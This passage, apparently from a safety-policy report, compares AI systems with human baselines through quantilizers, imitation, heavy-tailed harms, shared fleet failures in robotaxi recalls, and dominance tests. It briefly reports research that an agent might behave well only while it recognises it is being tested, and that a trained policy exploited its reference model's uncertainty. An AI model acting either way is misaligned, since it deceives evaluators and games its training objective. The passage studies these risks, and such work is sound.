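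The safety bound follows from this definition. Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total human probability of q, so it must divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It takes each of these with probability D(a)/q, and the discarded ones with probability zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, its probability is lower than D(a)/q.) No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it is for people. If each action is equally dangerous whoever takes it, adding up the chances of harm above t gives

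P(X > t) ≤ P(Y > t)/q for every t.

This is the first-order rule with an allowance of 1/q. The same factor applies to the expected excess in the second-order rule. In the first worked example, people caused severe harm in 10 of 10,000 tasks, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause it in up to 100. It would reach 100 only if all the severe harm people caused came from the most useful tenth of their actions. If usefulness and harm were unrelated, it would cause severe harm as often as people do.

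A bound of ten times the human risk is far weaker than "no riskier than a human", but nobody has to define harm to obtain it. The bound covers harms the developer never thought of, provided people rarely cause them.

A developer can offset the factor by starting from people who are safer than the baseline. In the earlier mixture of drivers, careful drivers caused 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and the average was 1.35. A quantilizer that chose from the top 40% of careful driving would cause at most 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which is below the average. If careful drivers were safer by the same ratio at every level of harm, the quantilizer would also meet the first-order rule against the average driver.

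This works only if the quantilizer chooses once for the whole trip. If it chose separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.5, a harmful sequence of ten actions could be up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as under human control. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Choosing among whole plans keeps the factor at 2, but the developer would need to know how often people follow each plan.

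Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple games using human demonstrations. Each agent received a misleading score, such as how far a simulated robot leaned forward instead of how far it travelled. Agents that maximized this score did badly at the real task in all three games, and quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that a real quantilizer only approximates the human distribution from a sample; with 380 pinball games, for example, the top 1% is about four games.

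*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), however, argues that limiting how strongly an agent optimizes would restrict all its planning and reduce its performance too much for the safeguard to be worthwhile. The objection is strongest when q is close to 1, where the safety bound is tightest and the AI does little more than copy people.

### Staying close to a model of people

Safe RLHF and RAD limit departures from the reference with a KL penalty, which controls rare actions much less tightly than a quantilizer does. Suppose a reference policy takes a harmful action once in a million decisions. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 from that reference could take it in about 9.5% of decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 has a divergence of at most 1, but it could take the action at most 2.7 times in a million decisions.

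In practice, the reference is often a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is risky. Suppose people would never take some action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. A quantilizer built on the imitator has a similar problem, because it would cap the action's probability at a multiple of 1% instead of at zero.

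The gap matters most in unfamiliar situations, where a good imitator should be unsure what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved that after a new event that is simple to describe, a policy can earn almost the maximum reward while staying fairly close to the imitator, even if the people being imitated would never behave that way. More training data reduces the problem very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. When the researchers trained a language model against this kind of reference, it exploited the reference model's uncertainty, and they describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

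Their proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already worked out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The imitator keeps a list of possible models of a person and gives more weight to those that have predicted the person's choices well. The probability that it takes an action is the lowest that any of the leading models assigns to that action. If the models give an action 11%, 22% and 44%, the imitator takes it 11% of the time. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the rest of the time the imitator asks the person to choose.

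If the correct model is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action on its own. The person may also take the action when asked, so the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the person's, where θ is the chance of asking. With θ at 2%, the factor for a single decision is 1.02, much smaller than a quantilizer's. The factors multiply over many decisions, but each shrinks towards 1 as the imitator learns and asks less often.

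Cohen and colleagues tested an imitator that could ask for help. It imitated a simulated travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and it considered about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left.

They also proved a bound for whole histories in a world that never resets, where one mistake can change everything that follows. Roughly, as an event's probability under the person's control approaches zero, so does the bound on its probability under the imitator's control. But the bound falls so slowly that it is of little practical use as a safety limit. With the travel agent's settings, it is far above 1 even for an event that the person would cause with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

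The guarantees also require that one of the imitator's models describes the person exactly, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. The full method takes too much computation to run without approximations. It also requires a person who can answer in time, which is plausible when an AI is booking travel but not when it is driving a car that is about to hit something.

### How imitation compares with dominance

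The first-order rule limits outcomes, while quantilizers and imitators limit the AI's actions. The table applies each method to a single decision in which people would cause some harm with probability one in a million.

| Method | Highest probability of the harm under the AI | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| First-order rule | 1 in a million | The harm measure is accurate and includes this harm |
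| RAD, uniform weights | No fixed limit | – |
| Imitator that asks 2% of the time | 1.02 in a million | One of the leading models is exactly right |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 in a million | The human probabilities are known |
| KL divergence of 1 from people | About 95,000 in a million | The human probabilities are known |

A perfect imitator would meet both dominance rules, because its harm distribution would equal the human one. It would also copy its demonstrators' mistakes, including drunk driving if they drove drunk, so the developer has to choose demonstrators as carefully as a regulator chooses a baseline. Unlike imitation, a dominance rule lets an AI brake faster than any person could, or refuse a job that people always accept, if the measured harm is low enough.

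Dominance is therefore the more useful requirement for an AI that should outperform people, but only for measured harms. A limit on unusual actions could supplement it for unmeasured ones. The AI would have to ask a person before doing something its human demonstrators almost never did, even if its record on measured harm was excellent.

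## Extreme harms and failures shared by many copies

A dominance rule compares the AI with people at every level of harm, including levels that people never reach. At those levels the human exceedance probability is zero, so the AI's must be zero too. Suppose System A, which causes harm in half as many tasks as people do, also has a one-in-a-million chance per task of causing a harm of 1,000. The worst human harm is 10. Above 10, System A's exceedance probability and expected excess are positive while the human figures are zero, so it fails both rules even though its average harm is more than a third below the human average. It would also fail if the chance were one in a trillion.

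The range of harms that people cause is also uncertain. A record of 10,000 human tasks contains only the harms that occurred during those tasks, and a longer record would probably contain a worse one. A regulator who treats the recorded maximum as the limit may fail an AI for a harm that people also cause on rare occasions. But a regulator who counts everything a person could do has to include drivers who deliberately steer into crowds, and the AI is then allowed a small probability of doing the same.

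### Removing the capability

One response is to accept the verdict and take away the AI's ability to cause the harm. Waymo did something like this in April 2026, after one of its empty robotaxis slowed down but didn't stop for deep flood water on a 40 mph road. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Waymo had no permanent fix, so on the same day it stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

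Removing a capability is harder to justify when people would use it often. Passengers whose robotaxi can't use the motorway still travel, either on ordinary streets or with a human driver. In the earlier illustration, people crashed four times as often per mile on city streets as on motorways. If robotaxis followed the same pattern, taking them off motorways would prevent some high-speed crashes but cause a larger number of low-speed ones.

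The case is stronger for irreversible harms. Osogami (2025) considers AI agents that might cause human extinction or a permanent global catastrophe in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*. Testing for such harms in the real world could cause them, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave well only until it is over. Osogami therefore proposes limiting how many consecutive actions an agent may take on its own. In the simplest version, if experience shows that every sequence of T − 1 actions has very low risk, the agent may take T.

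This limit is easy to check and needs no harm score. It assumes that developers can spot and exclude dangerous single actions, leaving only harmless ones. It also needs new evidence at each length, since many small extensions could otherwise add up to a risk that is no longer very low. Osogami also endorses other researchers' stricter proposal that nobody should build agents able to plan over long periods far better than people can.

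### Capping the range

The other response is to compare the AI with people only up to a certain level of harm, and to set an absolute limit on the probability of anything worse. Statisticians call a comparison over part of the range "restricted dominance".

Under the second-order rule, the result depends on whether the regulator caps the thresholds or the harms themselves. Suppose the cap is 10. If the regulator checks only thresholds up to 10 but counts each harm at its full size, the rare harm of 1,000 still affects the result. At a threshold of 9, System A's expected excess per 10,000 tasks is 17.9, compared with 10 for people, so it fails. If the regulator instead scores every harm above 10 as exactly 10, the catastrophe counts as one more severe harm. System A then causes 8.01 severe harms per 10,000 tasks, compared with 10 for people, and passes. The absolute limit then has to cover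 harm above the cap. If it allowed a harm above 10 in at most one task in a billion, System A would exceed it by a factor of 1,000.

An absolute limit makes sense where people have no record of causing a harm, because there is nothing to compare against. It also replaces a demand for zero probability, which no evidence could show, with a number that people can debate. But somebody has to choose that number, and counting can't verify it, since showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion tasks without an event. Manufacturers would also prefer a low severity cap, because harms above it drop out of the comparison with people. The cap should therefore be near the worst harm that people cause often enough to measure.

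A single probability limit for all harms above the cap would treat a harm of 11 like a harm of a million. The regulator could instead tighten the limit as harm grows, for example to one in a billion for harms above 10 and one in ten billion for harms above 100. But if the limit keeps falling at this rate, each tenfold step in severity can add the same amount to average harm, so the average could be infinite unless harm has a maximum. To prevent this, the limit has to fall faster than harm rises.

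### Heavy tails and infinite averages

A distribution has a heavy tail if its exceedance probability falls slowly as harm grows, usually as some power of the harm. For example, suppose harm exceeds t with probability 1/√t for every t of 1 or more. Then harm exceeds 10,000 with probability 1%. The average harm is the area under the exceedance curve. The area up to a harm of M is 2√M − 1, which grows without limit as M increases, so the average is infinite.

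The expected excess over any threshold is then infinite too. If people's harm had this distribution, and an AI caused harm a hundredth as often with the same spread of sizes, the second-order rule would compare infinity with infinity at every threshold. CVaR doesn't help because it can also be infinite, as *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) notes. The first-order rule would still show that the AI is safer. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews several comparisons of such risks that rely on first-order dominance.

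The problem is worse when average harm is infinite for humans but finite for the AI. The AI then passes the second-order rule, even if it causes a harm of exactly a million in every task.

An evaluator might not notice the problem, because the average of any actual record is finite. The one or two largest cases would make up much of that average, which would tend to rise as more cases were recorded.

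Real harm is always finite because there are only so many people to hurt. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* notes that money is finite too, but still considers infinite-mean models relevant to catastrophes. If harm has a maximum, its average is finite but depends heavily on that maximum. In the example, the average is 199 with a maximum of 10,000 and 1,999 with a maximum of a million. A regulator who used the second-order rule would therefore mostly be comparing two guesses about the worst possible case.

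The usual advice to spread risk can also fail when losses have heavy tails. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that for independent losses with the same infinite-mean Pareto distribution (a standard heavy-tailed model), an average of several losses is worse than a single loss under the first-order rule. In one example, a single loss exceeds 100 with probability 10%, but the average of two exceeds 100 with probability 14%. One huge loss is enough to make the average huge, and with two losses there are two chances of getting one. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes an extension in which the risk keeps growing as the losses are spread more evenly.

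The strict result, which seems to count against splitting work among several AI systems, holds only if harm has no maximum. With any maximum, however high, the single loss and the average of two have the same finite mean, so the first-order rule cannot rank them. Splitting the work may still make large harms more likely over a wide range below the maximum.

### Extrapolating from observed harms

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events beyond the largest one on record. Its most useful result here is that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which harms exceed a high threshold u roughly follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

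P(X > u + x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ describes the tail. A negative ξ means harm has a maximum, a positive ξ means a heavy tail, and a ξ of 1 or more means an infinite average. An evaluator estimates σ and ξ from the harms above u.

The method works well for short extrapolations. Suppose an evaluator has 100 harms above u and estimates ξ at 0.35. The standard error is about 0.135, so values of 0.2 and 0.5 are both quite plausible. With σ = 1, the two values give these results:

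| Excess over u | Probability if ξ = 0.2 | Probability if ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | 3% | 8% |
| More than 100 | 1 in 4.1 million | 1 in 2,600 |

A regulator could probably work with the uncertainty in the first row. The two estimates in the second row differ by a factor of about 1,600, and it's impossible to tell from the data which is more accurate.

More data would narrow the range only if the largest harms have the same causes as the observed ones. Data on a thousand crashes that dented bumpers or broke arms can help estimate the chance of a fatal crash, but not the chance that a software update will disable the brakes on every car. Each update may also change the distribution of harms, so an evaluator who pools ten versions to get enough severe cases may be estimating the tail for a system no longer in use.

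Simulation can produce rare events faster. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts an automated car among simulated road users who sometimes behave dangerously. It makes the dangerous behavior more frequent and calibrates it against real crash data. Sun and colleagues report that this estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation or driving. It can also reveal unknown weaknesses in how a car handles a jaywalker or a closed lane. However, its crash rate reflects only the dangers its designers included, and many cars failing at once is a different kind of event from one car crashing.

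### From one task to a thousand

If failures are independent, so that one task's failure gives no information about another's, either rule holds for the total harm whenever it holds for each task. Replacing people with the AI one task at a time shows why. The harm from the other tasks only shifts the threshold for comparing the AI with people on the changed task. The AI does no worse than people at any threshold, so each replacement leaves the total no riskier.

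The argument fails for copies of one AI system because they share software. Suppose 1,000 people each do a task, and each fails independently with probability 1%. If 1,000 copies of an AI do the tasks instead, either all of them fail, with probability 0.5%, or all succeed. Each copy is half as likely to fail as a person, so it meets the first-order rule on its own task.

| Total over 1,000 tasks | People | Copies |
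|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.996% | 0.5% |
| Chance of more than 20 failures | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Expected failures beyond 20 | below 0.01 | 4.9 |

The copies satisfy neither rule when it is applied to the total number of failures. They are far less likely than people to have any failures, but more likely to have more than 20, because their failures always come a thousand at a time.

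People could in theory all fail on the same day too, but if they fail independently, the chance of even 51 failures is less than one in a billion billion. At fleet level, a thousand simultaneous failures is therefore effectively outside the range of human harm. A one-in-a-million chance of joint failure would be too high for the strict rule.

Whether this is too strict depends on the harm. If only the total number of failures matters, the copies are preferable because they cause half as many. If a single failure were enough for a global catastrophe, the copies would also be much safer than independent agents, because they would almost always have no failures. Osogami describes how, when many people independently run the same randomized planning agent, the chance grows that one run finds a loophole with catastrophic results. At a one-in-a-million chance per run, a thousand runs a day would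 have about a 31% chance of at least one such result in a year. Joint failure is worse when damage grows faster than the number of failures, for instance because a city has enough tow trucks for ten stalled cars but not for a thousand.

Human drivers' crashes aren't fully independent either, because snow, a public holiday or a misleading road sign can cause many of them on the same day. A fair human baseline for a fleet therefore needs records of actual bad days. Scaling up one driver's risk as if crashes were independent would underestimate how often many happen together.

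### Faults that reached many driverless cars

The clearest examples so far are of cars that stopped. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the outage, which held up human drivers too. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars and reports that they blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles. Some robotaxis blocked each other, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society thinks such jams may be hard to untangle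 if the company treats each car as independent.

Another stoppage happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. A traffic officer said that 100 or more Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers waited on elevated roads for up to two hours. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, and that several other cars hit them from behind. Police reported no injuries. Baidu had still not published a cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so the lost connection is a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

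In both cities, a precaution that makes sense for one car worked badly when many cars took it. For a single car, stopping when it loses its connection or waiting for a person to check a junction is probably prudent. A test of harm per trip would count the precaution as a benefit but leave out the blocked ambulance, unless it also counted delays to other people.

The consequences also reached companies whose cars had kept working. Gioino reports that China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide a few weeks later. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China had lifted the suspension by July.

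Faults in driving itself have so far affected a few cars at a time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, describes five cases on one April day in which robotaxis in Phoenix drove past closure signs into motorway construction zones. On one day in May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The filing covers 3,871 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect, but only a few met the conditions that exposed it. This pattern falls between the example's independent people and its identical copies, and its scale is much closer to that of the people.

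The example leaves out an advantage of shared software, which is that a company can correct every copy at once. Waymo began updating its software on 16 June and had updated every car by 29 June, whereas no road authority could retrain 3,871 human drivers in two weeks. But a poor correction also reaches every copy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted 11 further incidents in closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California banned the cars from its motorways, and Waymo then withdrew them from motorways across the country, where they had been allowed in five of its 13 operating areas. The new recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

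NHTSA is also asking whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

These events show that shared faults, staff and connections can make many cars fail together. None of them resembles a thousand simultaneous crashes, so they don't show how likely such an event is. After the San Francisco outage, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should demand proof that it would handle an earthquake properly.

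### Different versions for different copies

A developer could reduce joint failures by running several versions of the software. Suppose the 1,000 copies use ten separately built versions, 100 copies each, and each version fails independently with probability 0.5%. The average is still five failures. Expected failures beyond 20 fall only from 4.9 to 4.0, because one failing version still causes 100 failures. Expected failures beyond 200 fall from 4 to about 0.0015. However, at least one version fails on 4.9% of occasions, compared with 0.5% when all copies share one version.

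That is a good exchange if a city can cope with 100 stalled cars but not with 1,000. Spreading the risk helps here, unlike in the infinite-mean example, because the harm has a maximum and spreading splits the largest event into smaller ones. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because ten versions that used the same maps, mobile network and remote staff would not fail independently. A company would also have to maintain and test all ten.

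### Growth in use

If an AI causes half as much harm per task as people but does five times as many tasks, total harm is 2.5 times as high.

Driving is likely to grow. Gioino cites robotaxis driving empty between fares, commuters accepting longer trips and lorries running around the clock. She also quotes Tony Han, who runs the Chinese robotaxi company WeRide, as predicting that automated vehicles will be ten times safer than people within a decade. If he is right, driving could grow tenfold before total harm passed its present level. With a smaller safety improvement, much less growth would cancel the gain.

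Expanding a deployment changes the kind of work agents do as well as the amount. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 American cities. A harm distribution from the first few cities may not hold in later ones.

The size of a joint failure grows with the fleet too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a recall that Waymo filed in May 2025. It covered 1,212 vehicles with software older than November 2024, about a quarter of the number in the November 2026 recalls. The two counts cover different software versions, so they are only a rough guide to growth. But if the chance of a joint failure stayed the same, the number of cars affected would have more than tripled, with no change in any single car's record.

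Transport policy can deal with the additional ordinary crashes that come with more traffic, but extreme harms from an AI doing more tasks may fall on millions of people who gained nothing from those tasks. A limit of one catastrophe per billion tasks would allow an average of one every ten years at 100 million tasks a year, and ten every year at 10 billion. An absolute limit on extreme harm should therefore cover all the AI's activity in a year, and the permitted probability per task should fall as use grows.

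### Per task, per fleet-year or both

A test per task shows whether the AI is competent and uses many observations, but it misses joint failures and growth in the fleet. A test per fleet-year, which compares the total harm from all copies over a year, includes both but yields only one observation a year. A fleet with a 0.5% annual chance of joint failure would have a 95% chance of going ten years without one.

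The fleet-year test also requires choosing which human total to compare the AI with. If an AI causes half as much harm per task as people do, and the number of tasks grows fivefold, its average total would still be half that of people doing the same number of tasks. The test would then mainly detect joint failure. But the AI's total would be 2.5 times the harm that people cause now, so it would fail if that were the baseline. The first comparison is fairer to an AI that does useful new work. The second is closer to what the public would experience, and to the British Act's aim that roads should be safer than they would otherwise be.

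Using both units seems better than choosing one. The dominance rule can apply per task to harms within the human range, while an absolute limit per fleet-year covers joint failures and harms above the cap. An absolute limit is more practical for fleet totals because a strict dominance rule would exclude almost any system whose copies share software, even one that prevented thousands of separate injuries.

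Evidence for the fleet-year limit has to come mostly from engineering. A tester can cut the connection to a hundred cars and watch what they do. 凤凰网 reports that a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, requires automated cars to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote help on their own. A company can also send each update to a few cars first. In the example, if a faulty update failed after reaching only 50 of 1,000 copies, expected failures beyond 20 would fall from 4.9 to 0.15. Sending updates to a few cars first doesn't help with a fault that appears only in an earthquake, because every car would have the update by then.

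## Testing dominance from data

People cause harms within the human range often enough for an evaluator to count them, but a record of tasks or miles is only a sample. An AI can have a better record than people at every level of harm through luck alone. A statistical test limits how often luck leads to a wrong conclusion. It starts with a null hypothesis, a claim the evaluator keeps unless the data contradict it. When data are scarce, the result depends mostly on which claim the evaluator starts with.

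### Which claim stands by default

Most tests of stochastic dominance take dominance as the null hypothesis and look for violations. Davidson and Duclos list tests of this kind by McFadden (1989), Barrett and Donald (2003) and several others. McFadden's test finds the harm level where the AI's exceedance curve is furthest above the human one in the sample. If chance could easily explain that gap, the test does not reject the claim that the AI is no riskier than people.

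It is also unlikely to be rejected when there are few data. System C, from the first worked example, causes 15 severe harms per 10,000 tasks where people cause 10. A study of 1,000 AI tasks and 1,000 human tasks would usually find only one or two severe harms on each side. An exact test comparing the two counts at the 5% significance level would detect the AI's higher risk less than 1% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 62,000 tasks on each side. A manufacturer who wanted C to pass would therefore have an incentive to run a small study.

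A test that fails to reject dominance has not proved it. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) says that people sometimes take such a result as a guarantee of dominance, and calls this "simply wrong".

Davidson and Duclos start from the opposite hypothesis, that dominance does not hold, so if the data contradict it, only dominance is left. A small study now fails to show dominance, which gives the manufacturer a reason to collect more data. However, a safer system may have to wait years for approval because its record is too short. Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer seems right for a system that nobody has used yet, since the manufacturer is making the claim and can usually produce the evidence. The older tests are still useful for showing that an AI is riskier than people.

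### The weakest level decides

Davidson and Duclos use a test that Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh proposed in 1994. At each harm level, the evaluator calculates

(p_H − p_A) / √( p_H(1 − p_H)/n_H + p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A ),

where p_H and p_A are the shares of human and AI tasks with harm above that level, and n_H and n_A are the numbers of tasks. This is the difference between the two shares divided by its standard error. Statisticians call it a t statistic, although this t has nothing to do with the harm level t. The evaluator then takes the smallest value over all levels. The AI passes if even that value is above 1.645, the usual cut-off for a one-sided test at 5%.

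Suppose each system in the worked example does 10,000 tasks, people do another 10,000, and all the counts equal their expected values.

| System | t statistic, any harm | t statistic, severe harm | Significant evidence that the AI is riskier at some level | Significant evidence that it is safer at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 | 0.5 | No | No |
| B | −1.2 | 1.3 | No | No |
| C | 11.8 | −1.0 | No | No |

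All three systems would pass a test that assumes dominance and fail one that assumes non-dominance, even though only A meets the first-order rule. With 100,000 tasks on each side, the violations by B and C become significant, at −3.9 and −3.2. System A's result for severe harm reaches only 1.5, so A still fails the test that assumes non-dominance. A would need about 280,000 tasks on each side for an 80% chance of passing.

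System A would have passed a comparison of average harm after 10,000 tasks, with a t statistic of 2.6. The second-order rule doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed, because only severe harms exceed a threshold of 1, where the t statistic is again 0.5.

Usually, an evaluator who runs many tests has to make each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. The minimum-t test doesn't need this correction, because the AI passes only if its t statistic is above 1.645 at every level, so adding levels can only make passing harder. If the AI isn't safer at every level, it is no better than people at one or more of them, and the chance that its t statistic is above 1.645 there is at most about 5%.

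In small samples, the test is stricter than its stated 5% significance level. Davidson and Duclos simulated a borderline case in which the two curves touched at one point. With 64 observations from one population and 43 from the other, the test wrongly found dominance in 0.9% of trials. With 512 and 379 observations, it did so in 3.9%. This strictness also makes the test very poor at detecting true dominance in samples of up to about 500.

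The remedy is a bootstrap, which draws artificial samples from the data. It reweights the observations as little as possible until the two curves just touch, draws many samples from this borderline case, and checks how often their minimum is as large as the one in the real data. In simulations with observations all along the scale, the bootstrap's error rate was close to 5% with 128 observations, and the test had some power with 64. But when harms are rare, the number of harmful events is a better guide to reliability than the number of tasks.

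### Why nobody can prove dominance over the whole range

Suppose harm can take any value, so that no two harms are equal, and the AI has the better record at every level. The worst harm in the data must then come from a human task. At a level just below that harm, one of the n human tasks exceeds the level and no AI task does. The t statistic there is √(n/(n − 1)), which is about 1 whether n is a hundred or a billion. The minimum t statistic across all levels can't be higher than this, so it never reaches the critical value of 1.645. Davidson and Duclos conclude that with continuous distributions no amount of data can reject non-dominance over the whole range.

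No valid test can reliably confirm that an AI is distributionally no riskier than the human baseline. For any safe AI, one can imagine a near copy that behaves identically except that it causes a catastrophe in one task in a trillion. The copy breaks the rule, so a valid test may approve it at most 5% of the time. The two would almost always produce the same data, so the test can't approve the original much more often. According to Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues, Berger proved in 1988 that the most powerful valid test ignores the data and declares dominance at random 5% of the time.

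The solution is restricted dominance, which the previous section used for other reasons. The evaluator tests dominance only up to a stated harm level and relies on an absolute limit for worse harms. The data determine how high that level can be. If people and the AI do the same number of tasks, and no AI harm exceeds the level, an exact test at 5% significance needs at least five human harms above it. If the risks were equal, all five harms would fall on the human side one time in 32. With three harms, the chance is one in eight. The t statistic is about √k for k human harms, so it would pass 1.645 with only three, but that approximation is poor for so few events. Even an AI with a perfect record therefore can't be shown to be safer above the level of the fifth-worst human harm.

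A regulator can fix the range in advance or let the evaluator report the longest range that passes. Davidson and Duclos reported the longest range in a study of poverty, with samples of 25,000 households in Britain and 49,600 in the United States. They found, at the 5% significance level, that Britain had less poverty than the United States for every poverty line from $1,550 to $5,680 a year. The endpoint works like a confidence limit. The evaluator would report too long a range only if the test passed at a level where the AI is no better than people, and the chance of that is again at most about 5%.

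The two approaches complement each other. The regulator sets a fixed cap based on which harms matter, and the range over which the manufacturer can prove dominance grows as data accumulate. The AI passes once that range reaches the cap.

A scale with only a few grades puts many harms in the top grade, which is why every test in the table above covers the scale's whole range. This only seems to avoid the problem, because the tests can't compare harms that share a grade. If the top grade is "fatal", for example, it includes both crashes that kill one person and crashes that kill fifty.

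### Discarding a share of each distribution

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues keep the whole range but test for approximate dominance, which, unlike complete dominance, can be shown from data. They calculate the smallest share π of each distribution that one would have to discard before dominance held. The evaluator chooses a tolerance and tests whether π is below it. In their sample of 12-year-olds, the girls were taller than the boys at every rank once the researchers left out the shortest 4.6% of girls and the tallest 4.6% of boys. To make the boys taller at every rank, they would have had to discard 12.3% of each.

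For harm, π is the largest amount by which the AI's exceedance curve rises above the human one. It is 25 in 10,000 for System B and 5 in 10,000 for System C. The outcomes to discard are the AI's most harmful tasks and the humans' least harmful ones.

Ignoring the worst observations makes sense if they are likely to be measurement errors, but in a safety test they are usually what the regulator most needs to know about. With a tolerance of 5%, an AI could pass while killing someone in nearly one task in twenty. The tolerance would have to be well below the human rate of severe harm, which is 10 in 10,000 in the example, and that requires much more data. Under the most cautious version of the test, an AI whose curve never rose above the human one in the sample would need about 540 tasks each for the AI and the humans to pass at a tolerance of 5%, and about 135 million each at a tolerance of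 one in 10,000. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues prefer a version that estimates the variance from the data, which should need far fewer tasks when harm is rare.

### How much exposure a test needs

The data may contain no events of the most severe kind. If the true rate of such events is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is 3, so after n miles without an event the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

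Kalra and Paddock applied this to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The corresponding distances are only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

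A record of 50 million miles without a death is weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. If the human rate is 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet with the same rate would average 0.65 deaths over that distance and have none about 52% of the time. The 95% upper confidence limit on the fleet's rate is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate.

Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because most safe fleets would have a death on the way.

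| True death rate compared with people | Chance of no deaths in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| 20% lower | 9% |
| 50% lower | 22% |
| 90% lower | 74% |

A fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to show the same thing, and a fleet with two would need about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet 20% safer than people would need 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of a significant result, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. A fleet only 5% safer would need 215 billion. By the same formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion.

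Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That still holds for a new company with a hundred cars, but the 4,488 cars in Waymo's recent recalls could cover 275 million miles in a little over three months at the same non-stop pace.

Kalra and Paddock ignored everything about a car except how far it had driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objects that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first. The researcher and colleagues instead ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose earlier evidence justified 90% confidence that a car had a tenth of the human death rate, and the only other possibility was twice the human rate. If the human rate is 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, driving 50 million miles without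 a death would raise that confidence to 97%. Had it started at 50%, it would rise only to 77%. This better describes what a clean record adds, but a regulator then has to check the evidence behind the 90%.

### When the human record is uncertain

The figure of 275 million miles is calculated as if the human death rate were known exactly. Kalra and Paddock question this assumption because one year's deaths only estimate the underlying rate, people don't report every crash, and the rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They recommend a test that allows for uncertainty in both the human and autonomous-vehicle rates, which requires more miles.

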